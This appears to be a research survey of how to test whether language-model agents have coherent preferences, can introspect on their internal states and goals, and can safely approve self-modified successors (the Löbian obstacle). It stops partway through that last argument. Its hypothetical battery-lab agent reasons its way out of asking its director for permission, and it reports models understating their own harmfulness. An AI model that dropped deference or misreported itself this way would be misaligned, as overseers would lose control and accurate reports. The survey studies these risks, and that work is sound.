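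Comparing sure outcomes tests transitivity and, at best, completeness. To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The fit assigns each lottery a utility, which in this example should equal the average of the utilities of \$100 and \$0. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable. The same was true when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was compared with the utilities of individual candidates winning.

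Their evidence on completeness is weaker. They use decisiveness as a proxy, but a forced choice hides preferential gaps, because a model that cannot compare the egg with the album still has to answer A or B. They acknowledge that decisive answers could be arbitrary.

### Labels and third options

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the results. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, and when the prompts contained typing errors, were reworded or used labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also swapped the order of each pair and combined the answers, which turns out to be necessary but has a side effect.

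Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. A model with no preference for either label would split its choices evenly and score 1 on their index. GPT-4o scored 0.009, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 scored 0.000, and the highest score was 0.836, from Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the models picked one label nearly every time. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can distort choices between options that are close in value.

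For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could remove the bias because they could read the raw score that the model gives each possible answer. They present each pair in both orders, measure label A's lead over label B each time, and take half the difference between the two leads. Suppose a model gives label A a bonus of 3 and prefers portfolio X to portfolio Y by 1. Label A then leads by 4 when it stands for X and by 2 when it stands for Y. Half the difference is 1, which is the preference without the bonus.

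A tester who sees only the choices can't do this as cleanly. With random sampling, the model in the example picks X 98% of the time when X comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, but without the bonus it would be 73%. If the tester turns the randomness off, the model picks A in both orders and looks exactly indifferent. Averaging over the two orders therefore cancels the bias but makes preferences look weaker than they are. Some of the growing decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues found could reflect weaker label bias in the larger models rather than stronger preferences.

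After this correction, all twelve models reliably preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and their rankings were transitive in at least 85.7% of the triples that could test transitivity. They did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. In the standard model of noisy choice, adding such an option shouldn't change the odds between the first two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. Scores on this test ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4, and a score of 0.122 on a single comparison would mean that the odds changed about fifteenfold. The third portfolio mostly left the order of preference intact but changed its strength, which a test that shows only two options cannot detect.

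### Ladders of graded options

A utility function can fit a fixed list of outcomes and still fail on slightly different ones. Ajayi and colleagues tested for this with sets of seven graded statements, which they call ladders. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. GPT-5.5 then audited the ladders. A ladder passed only if it met several checks, including that GPT-5.5 put the seven statements in exactly the intended order and agreed with that order in at least 95% of direct comparisons. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. Each model tested compared the statements in each ladder with 30 fixed statements, which produced 3,000 curves per model.

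The experiment covered ten models, six of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 16 configurations. On average, 59.5% of the curves had no reversal, and the rest failed. The failure rate ranged from 19.9% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on to 89.9% for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without any training as an assistant. That last figure may be too high, because the model's scores come from exact probabilities instead of counts out of 20, so even a tiny dip counts as a reversal.

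The table gives the results for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested in both modes. A "clear upward trend" means that the model chose the ladder statement more often as it improved, according to a statistical test that allows for local dips.

| Model | No reversal, reasoning off | No reversal, reasoning on | Clear upward trend, off | Clear upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
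| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time, so confusion about which rungs were better doesn't explain the failures. A model can choose rung 5 over rung 4 when the two are compared directly, but choose rung 5 less often than rung 4 against the same outside statement.

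This result is compatible with a cycle rate below 1% because the two tests count different things. If a model picks the ladder statement 90% of the time on one rung and 80% on the next, the curve fails, but there is no cycle because the model favours the ladder statement both times. Each curve also has six steps at which it can fail. Neighbouring rungs are close together by design, while three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart.

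The scale result did not carry over. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Ministral 3B, a very small model, avoided reversals on 58.2% of its curves, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more consistent. Three sizes from one family are also weak evidence for a general claim about scale, so the finding is better read as a counterexample to a smooth trend than as evidence that scale doesn't matter.

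Reasoning appeared to improve consistency more than model size did. It raised the share of curves without a reversal in five of the six models, by up to 32.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, and lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models that reason before answering comply more often with the four axioms of expected utility. Inducing an emotion through prompts or internal adjustments modestly reduced compliance.

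However, the last two columns of the table make the ladder result harder to interpret. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% on every rung has no reversals, so a model that always picks the same side passes without responding to the ladder. Opus 4.6 with reasoning on has the fewest reversals of all 16 configurations, but it also has the fewest clear trends, and its average curve is nearly flat. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six models. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may just be that the models' choices became more one-sided.

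Conversely, noise can make a consistent model look inconsistent. If a model's true win rates rise gently from 40% to 60% over the seven rungs, 20 trials per rung will almost certainly produce a dip somewhere, even though the model's ranking is perfect. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so noise is a less likely explanation for most of the failures. They also found large differences between topics. Religion and personal freedom were among the worst, and "life and species" was the best. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But only one of the 100 ladders is about religion, three are about personal freedom and four are about life and species, so this pattern needs a larger test.

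Zhou and Ackerman's data include a simpler series of options that differ only in the number of lives saved. The fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with that number (an average rank correlation of 0.9998). Counting is easier than judging quality, and a fitted utility averages over many comparisons, which smooths out small dips. A tester looking for inconsistencies should examine the raw choices as well as the fit.

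### Prices that don't add up

Choices between pairs mainly show how a model ranks the options. A tester who also wants to know *how much* better one option is could try asking for prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a customer's preferences and asked for dollar amounts in two ways. They asked for the most the customer would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also showed the models two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

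If both answers come from the same dollar utility, they have to agree. Suppose the customer would pay \$300 for flight X, which costs \$250, and \$400 for flight Y, which costs \$320. The customer gains \$50 from X and \$80 from Y, so they would be indifferent between the flights if the price of Y rose by \$30. Any answer to the direct question other than \$30 is inconsistent with the model's own valuations.

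Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. Depending on the model, the two methods gave results that differed by more than chance would explain in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5%. They also fitted a single utility function to all the answers. Its typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

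Counting cycles would miss this kind of failure. An agent might value A at \$10 more than B, B at \$10 more than C, and A at \$50 more than C. Its ranking is transitive, but no set of dollar values for A, B and C fits all three differences, so a trader can exploit it. Starting with C, the agent pays \$49 to swap it for A, then accepts \$11 to swap A for B and another \$11 to swap B for C, which leaves it with C again and \$27 less than it started with.

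The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the study provides little evidence about whether their own choices are coherent. It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at every price. Answers to two types of question may not be interchangeable, so a tester who pools them could get a utility function that describes neither set.

### Do the preferences affect anything else?

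The tests so far compare one set of answers with another. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a given museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the A-or-B format, but the model is still stating a preference rather than acting on one.

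Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They told each model it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. The tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged each pair of texts without seeing the incentive.

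More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for that text. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce one, and neither did turning reasoning on for the essays.

A null result like this could simply mean that the judges were insensitive or that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman ran several controls to rule this out:

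- A direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time against the same prompt without it, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations.
- Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time.
- Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no cause at all, after the removal of outright refusals.

The models could therefore write better or worse, and the judges could detect the difference. But high-ranked outcomes didn't produce better writing than low-ranked ones. They also didn't produce better writing than a prompt with no outcome at all, even when 1,000 human lives were at stake. This second comparison matters because the low-ranked outcomes were often good too, such as saving one person instead of sixty, so a decent agent might try hard for both.

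The results for harmful causes are harder to reconcile with the view that outcomes don't motivate these models, because the outcome changed the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the effect may be a mild form of refusal. It shows that a model can respond to what its work is for, but not that each model's individual ranking matters. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may affect what a model recommends or declines to do without affecting how well it writes.

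### Interpreting a fit, a failed ladder and a missing effect

A good fit on held-out pairs lets a tester predict the model's answers to further questions of the same form about similar outcomes. If the questions included lotteries, and each lottery's utility was close to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, the tester can also say that the model approximates expected utility in that domain. But 94% accuracy falls short of satisfying the axioms, so a theorem that assumes them doesn't automatically apply. The tester should also try adding a third option to the pairs before using the fit to predict choices from longer menus.

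When a ladder fails, it is worth repeating the trials around the dip and checking that the model can tell the two rungs apart. If the dip persists and crosses 50%, the tester has found a real cycle: the model picks the original statement over the alternative, the improved statement over the original, and the alternative over the improved statement. A dip that stays on one side of 50% shows only that the strength of the preference is unstable. A ladder without a dip is also worth checking, in case the curve is flat.

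Offering these outcomes as incentives in this way made no noticeable difference to this kind of work. That is good evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a list of things the model will strive for, but much weaker evidence about an agent that chooses between *actions*, such as which email to send or which file to delete. To learn whether preferences guide those choices, a tester would have to have the agent choose between such actions and see whether the fitted utilities predict its choices.

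## Testing whether an agent can reason about its own goals and thinking

A fitted utility function may predict a model's choices well, but it doesn't show whether the model could describe or question its own preferences. Simply asking the model is a poor test, because language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and can produce a convincing self-description whether or not it is true. A test of reflectivity has to compare an agent's reports about itself with something the tester knows independently.

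Reflectivity includes at least three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. An agent may be able to detect its internal states as they occur, know its dispositions and goals (which show up only across many situations), or re-examine its goals and act on what it concludes.

### Concept injection

To check a report about an internal state, the tester needs to know what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gets around this by creating the state. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, and some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. *Concept injection* adds such a pattern artificially:

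1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before it replies. Do the same for many other words.
2. Subtract the average recording for the other words from the one for "bread". The result is a vector $v$ that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials.
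4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Meanwhile, replace the activations $h$ at the chosen layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.
5. Repeat the conversation with nothing added, to count false alarms.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the right concept, and reported a thought before naming that concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could work out from its own text that something is wrong.

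Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the production models Lindsey tested raised a false alarm in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A report of an injected thought was therefore good evidence of one, but the models missed so many that a denial was very weak evidence that there was none. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

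The models also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models use their internal states without being told to look for them. He forced a model to reply "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced reply had no such effect. The model seems to check the word against what it had been preparing to write. Injection worked best at a different layer here than when models were asked to report their thoughts,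 so the two tasks probably rely on different mechanisms.

### Detection rates depend on training and prompts

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied where the ability to detect injected thoughts comes from, mostly in Google's open model Gemma3-27B. Before its training as an assistant, the model reported injected thoughts about 40% of the time whether or not there were any. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, false alarms stayed high until direct preference optimization, a stage that trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair it is shown. Training on the better answers alone didn't work, so the contrast within each pair seems to matter. The pairs didn't need to cover any particular subject.

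Later training also holds the ability back. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's activations. When Macar and colleagues removed that direction, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, with some false alarms. In a separate experiment, they trained a single vector that is always added to the model's activations. It raised detection of concepts not used to train the vector by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. A model can therefore be capable of detecting far more than it does by default.

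Prompts can make a similar difference. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation and removed them before asking about the injection, so the model could rely only on stored traces of its earlier computation. With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of the model answering "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

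The table compares these results with a replication in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which used 821 concepts and two much larger open models.

| Model and condition | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
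| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma3-27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt | 0.3% | not measured | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, explanatory document | 39.9% | not measured | 0.8% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The injection strengths differ, Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers, and the figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are probabilities of the word "yes" instead of counts of answers.

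Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, and their two highest scores came from different ones. The best accuracy, averaged over the success rates on trials with and without an injection, was 84.0%. (By this measure, the 39.9% and 0.8% in the table come to 69.6%.) The prompt that reached 84.0% asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, and replaced the explanatory document with meaningless filler text. The model did about equally well when the prompt wrongly described a change to its weights, so it didn't need an accurate account of the mechanism. The effect also varies between models. The explanatory document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

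The other high score measures how well the model identified which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. A perfect answer would carry $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of information. The best prompt, which used poetic language and a text about human introspection, reached 1.66 bits, about as much as narrowing nine candidates to three. The model nearly always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues took this score from a layer near the end of the network, not from the model's final output. The signals weakened in the last few layers, so a tester who reads only the model's answers will miss some of what the network represents.

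### Simpler explanations

An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on plain factual questions, but a shift of up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids (they don't). The largest shift on questions about injection was 39.1 points.

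Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that were closer to the original prompt and got less reassuring results. At one setting, Qwen3-235B reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At some layers, though, reports about itself were clearly more common than any of these errors, so a bias towards answering yes explains only part of the effect.

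Macar and colleagues argue against one version of the yes-bias explanation, in which a vector triggers detection only by pointing along some fixed "yes" direction $d$. If this were true, then for any two concepts A and B, at most one of $v_A - v_B$ and $v_B - v_A$ should trigger detection, because opposite vectors can't both point along $d$. Among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of cases.

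A model might also claim to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate was 18%, about the same as before. Macar and colleagues got a similar result in open models, and detection also persisted when the prompt penalized mentioning any concept.

The best-supported explanation is that the models detect something odd without knowing what it is. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models could inspect the injected thought, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". When they name the right concept, the injection may have directly caused the answer, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread"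 anyway. Lederman and Mahowald raise the same doubt about Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' identification results.

The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma is consistent with this account. Certain components in the later layers, which they call *gates*, promote the answer "No" by default. Hundreds of thousands of weaker components in earlier layers, the *evidence carriers*, each respond to disturbances in particular directions. When enough of them respond, they suppress the gates and the model can answer "Yes". At a higher injection strength than in the table, resetting the gates to their normal activity cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies on largely separate, later parts of the network.

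Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection into their activations from an odd prompt. They added trials in which they didn't alter the activations directly, but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when "the text was manipulated" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states *as* its own. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large could also pass.

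This is a demanding standard, since an obsessive prompt does change what goes on inside the model, and people are often wrong about where a thought came from. Lindsey accepts that an anomaly detector could explain his results and that he hasn't directly shown that the models represent their own states. So the researchers disagree less about what the models do than about whether to call it "introspection". An agent may be able to detect unusual internal states in a crude way, but that is no reason to trust its account of why it made an ordinary decision.

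### Knowing one's own dispositions

A tester can't inject a disposition, such as a tendency to take risks, at a single moment, but developers can train one into a model and then ask the model about it. In 2025, in work that Lindsey describes, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky decisions, without describing the behaviour in words. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code could likewise report that their code was insecure.

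Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made the test quantitative in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights, such as how much one feature should count relative to another. The models then reported those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge. However, the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training, instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

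*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), follows up on Betley and colleagues' work by testing whether models' self-reports still match their behaviour after it changes twice. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' measured harmfulness averaged 0.71 after the first stage and 0.43 after the second. Their ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14.

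The self-ratings moved in the right direction and correlated strongly with measured harmfulness across 15 models ($\rho = 0.79$), but they fell much further than the harmfulness scores did. The two scales aren't quite comparable, since the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each question. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked, especially for the two smaller models. The correlation might also arise simply because a model that gives nasty answers to most questions will probably give a nasty answer to a question about itself.

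Quirks deliberately trained into a model may be unusually easy for it to report. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour when nobody had specially trained that behaviour into them for the experiment. Its nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. For each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model showed the behaviour in various situations and asked it to predict those rates. When the models were given only a description of the situations, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was just 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24.

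The correlation of 0.24 seems to come from a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, which the models apply to themselves, rather than from self-knowledge. When asked about "capable AI agents in general", the same models gave predictions that correlated at 0.28 with their own behaviour, and the average of *other* models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly still, at 0.35. Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models predicted harmful behaviour at a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

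The newer models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no detectable gain in self-knowledge over smaller models, although the data can't rule out a small one. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, concludes from its own benchmark that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. It also finds that this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks, so a model that predicts its own behavior well on one task may not do so on another.

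Any test of self-knowledge should compare how well an agent describes itself with how well other agents can describe it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) includes this comparison in its definition of introspection, counting a process only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, a correct self-description isn't enough if another model could have written it just as easily.

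Developers can also train models to report on themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviour it has acquired. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried this on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour, but the rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

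### Re-examining a goal

An agent could describe its goals perfectly and never question them. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, were interested in what happens when it does. They picture an agent's plan as a stack, with its highest goal at the top and its current task at the bottom. An agent working for a battery laboratory might have this stack:

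- do what the director wants
- find a cheaper battery material
- test material A
- order a sample of A

If the agent learns that A is toxic, it should drop the last two items and look for another material. Lucassen and colleagues call this *stepping back*, and propose a rule for when to do it. The agent should step back if there is any item in the stack from which replanning, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. We can write the stack as $g_1,\dots,g_n$, with the current task $g_n$ at the bottom, and let $P(I; g_1,\dots,g_i)$ be the task that the agent would arrive at if it kept only the top $i$ items and planned again with information $I$. The agent should step back if

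$$P(I; g_1,\dots,g_i) \ne g_n \quad \text{for some } i < n$$

An agent that steps back sooner than this wastes time working out the same plan again, while stepping back later wastes time on a plan it will abandon. Lucassen and colleagues therefore expect agents to come closer to the rule as they get better at long tasks. This is dangerous because the rule has no exception for the top of the stack, so if $i = 0$, the agent reconsiders even its highest goal. If it would give up that goal on reflection, getting better at planning will eventually lead it to do so.

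This requires the agent to re-examine its plans and to have a goal it wouldn't keep after re-examining it. Lucassen and colleagues tested for each condition separately, in models that are now far behind the best.

To test whether a model can step back and reconsider its approach, Lucassen and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. None of the equations could be factored, so the models had to switch. The researchers cut each solution off at regular intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that follows the rule should start answering yes just when it switches in practice. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. However, different wordings of the question produced quite different answers, and the researchers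 had no good way to choose between the wordings.

The other experiment used Dominion, a card game in which players buy cards to build a deck. The models compared six cards two at a time, saying which they would rather have. Lucassen and colleagues searched the answers for cycles, showed the model each one and asked whether it wanted to remove it. They repeated this with 50 sets of cards and six wordings of the question. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

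Lucassen and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they consider them. The experiment gives only limited support for that. The models said they would remove a cycle, but the experiment didn't test whether their later choices changed. Also, a preference between cards is a means to winning the game, so correcting it doesn't change the goal of winning. It is also unclear whether fewer cycles are a cause for concern, because GPT-4 might have been moving towards a stable set of preferences that includes accepting human control.

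Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave newer models more freedom to act on their conclusions. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro, could rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it was finished. In some of the 54 runs, the model was told to create a better or happier version of itself, and in others it was given no goal. The two Claude models chose to stop in every run. GPT-4o chose to stop in only 11% of its runs, and when Stroganov extended one of its unfinished runs, it reached 101 rounds of revision.

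The values the models wrote into their prompts, such as honesty and curiosity, stayed much the same throughout. This is some evidence that repeated self-examination doesn't automatically make a model's goals drift. But Stroganov analysed the text of the prompts, not whether the models' behaviour changed. The models also had no particular reason to give up the values they started with. A harder test would give them a goal that conflicts with those values and let them discover the conflict themselves.

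### A new goal with the same weights

Suppose that the battery laboratory's agent has always followed the director's wishes without considering why. One day the director rejects a promising material, and the agent thinks about its reasons for the first time. It concludes that it cares about cheap batteries and was following the director only because that seemed the best way to get them. From then on, it orders samples without asking the director.

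Nobody has retrained the agent, and it hasn't edited its code. Let $h$ be its history before this reasoning and $r$ the reasoning itself. Its policy $\pi$ covers every possible history, so it can contain both

$$\pi(h) = \text{ask the director} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(h\,r) = \text{order the sample}$$

On Everitt and colleagues' definition, the policy is the same before and after, but the history it responds to has changed. We could say that the agent had the second goal all along and has only now noticed it, or that it has acquired a new one. Either way, the director sees an agent that used to ask for permission and no longer does. This already happens on a smaller scale in current models. Blandfort and Pawar found that turning reasoning on changed some of the behaviour they measured, with the weights unchanged.

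How long the change lasts depends on what happens to the reasoning $r$. If the agent has no memory between conversations, the next conversation starts without $r$, and the agent asks for permission again unless it repeats the same reasoning. If it saves its conclusion in a notes file, the new goal carries over. The change is then self-modification if we count the file as part of the agent.

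## Checking whether a proof-based agent can trust its successor

An agent that can rewrite itself needs a way to decide which rewrites to accept. The strictest rule would be to accept only rewrites that it has proved will have good results. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied an agent that requires such a proof before every action. They found that it has trouble approving even a successor that shares its goal and way of reasoning. They call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem.

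### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let $T$ be a proof system, meaning a fixed list of axioms and rules from which a computer can derive theorems. $T$ must include at least Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. We write $T \vdash S$ if $T$ proves the statement $S$. Since we can code proofs as numbers, some statements of arithmetic are about what $T$ proves. We write $\Box S$ for the arithmetic statement that $T$ proves $S$.

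The agent has a goal $G$ and takes an action $a$ only if $T \vdash a \rightarrow G$. Suppose it controls the valves of a reservoir, and $G$ is that the reservoir never overflows. Before it opens a valve, it has to prove that if it does, the reservoir will never overflow. For simplicity, we assume that the agent has an exact description of the reservoir and that nothing happens by chance.

Now the agent designs a faster controller with the same goal and the same rule. Building this successor is an action like any other, so $T$ has to prove that if the agent builds it, $G$ will hold. The agent has the successor's code, from which it can prove that for every action $b$,

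$$\text{the successor takes } b \;\rightarrow\; \Box(b \rightarrow G)$$

What it needs to prove is that for every action $b$,

$$\text{the successor takes } b \;\rightarrow\; (b \rightarrow G)$$

(It also has to prove that the reservoir will be fine if the successor does nothing, which we can assume is easy.) To get from the first line to the second, the agent must be able to infer $S$ from $\Box S$. The programmers who chose $T$ would make this inference without hesitation, because they chose $T$ believing that its theorems are true.

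The agent could avoid the inference by working out every action the successor will ever take and proving that each one is safe. But then it would have done all the successor's thinking in advance, and there would be little point in building the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the agent to reason about the successor's actions only in general terms. The problem of reasoning reliably about a smarter successor in this way is called *Vingean reflection*. That is also the title of a technical paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in its *New report* (2015).

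### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if $T \vdash \Box S \rightarrow S$, then $T \vdash S$. So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true" only for statements $S$ that it can already prove.

The proof uses three facts about provability. If $T$ proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A$, because the proof of $A$ can be checked inside $T$. It proves $\Box(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (\Box A \rightarrow \Box B)$, because a proof of $A \rightarrow B$ and a proof of $A$ can be combined into a proof of $B$. And it proves $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$, which is the first fact stated inside $T$. The proof also uses Kurt Gödel's technique for writing sentences that refer to themselves to construct a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $S$", so that $T \vdash L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow S)$.

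Assume that $T \vdash \Box S \rightarrow S$. Then $T$ proves each of these lines:

1. $L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow S)$, from the definition of $L$.
2. $\Box\big(L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow S)\big)$, because $T$ has proved line 1.
3. $\Box L \rightarrow \Box(\Box L \rightarrow S)$, by the second fact.
4. $\Box L \rightarrow (\Box\Box L \rightarrow \Box S)$, by the second fact again.
5. $\Box L \rightarrow \Box S$, because $\Box L$ implies $\Box\Box L$ by the third fact.
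6. $\Box L \rightarrow S$, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. $L$, because line 6 is exactly what $L$ amounts to.
8. $\Box L$, because $T$ has proved line 7.
9. $S$, from lines 6 and 8.

The assumption comes in only at line 6. Without it, the argument stops at line 5, which is harmless.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

Suppose we try to help the agent by giving it general trust in its own proofs:

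1. For every statement $S$, $T \vdash \Box S \rightarrow S$.
2. By Löb's theorem, $T \vdash S$ for every statement $S$.
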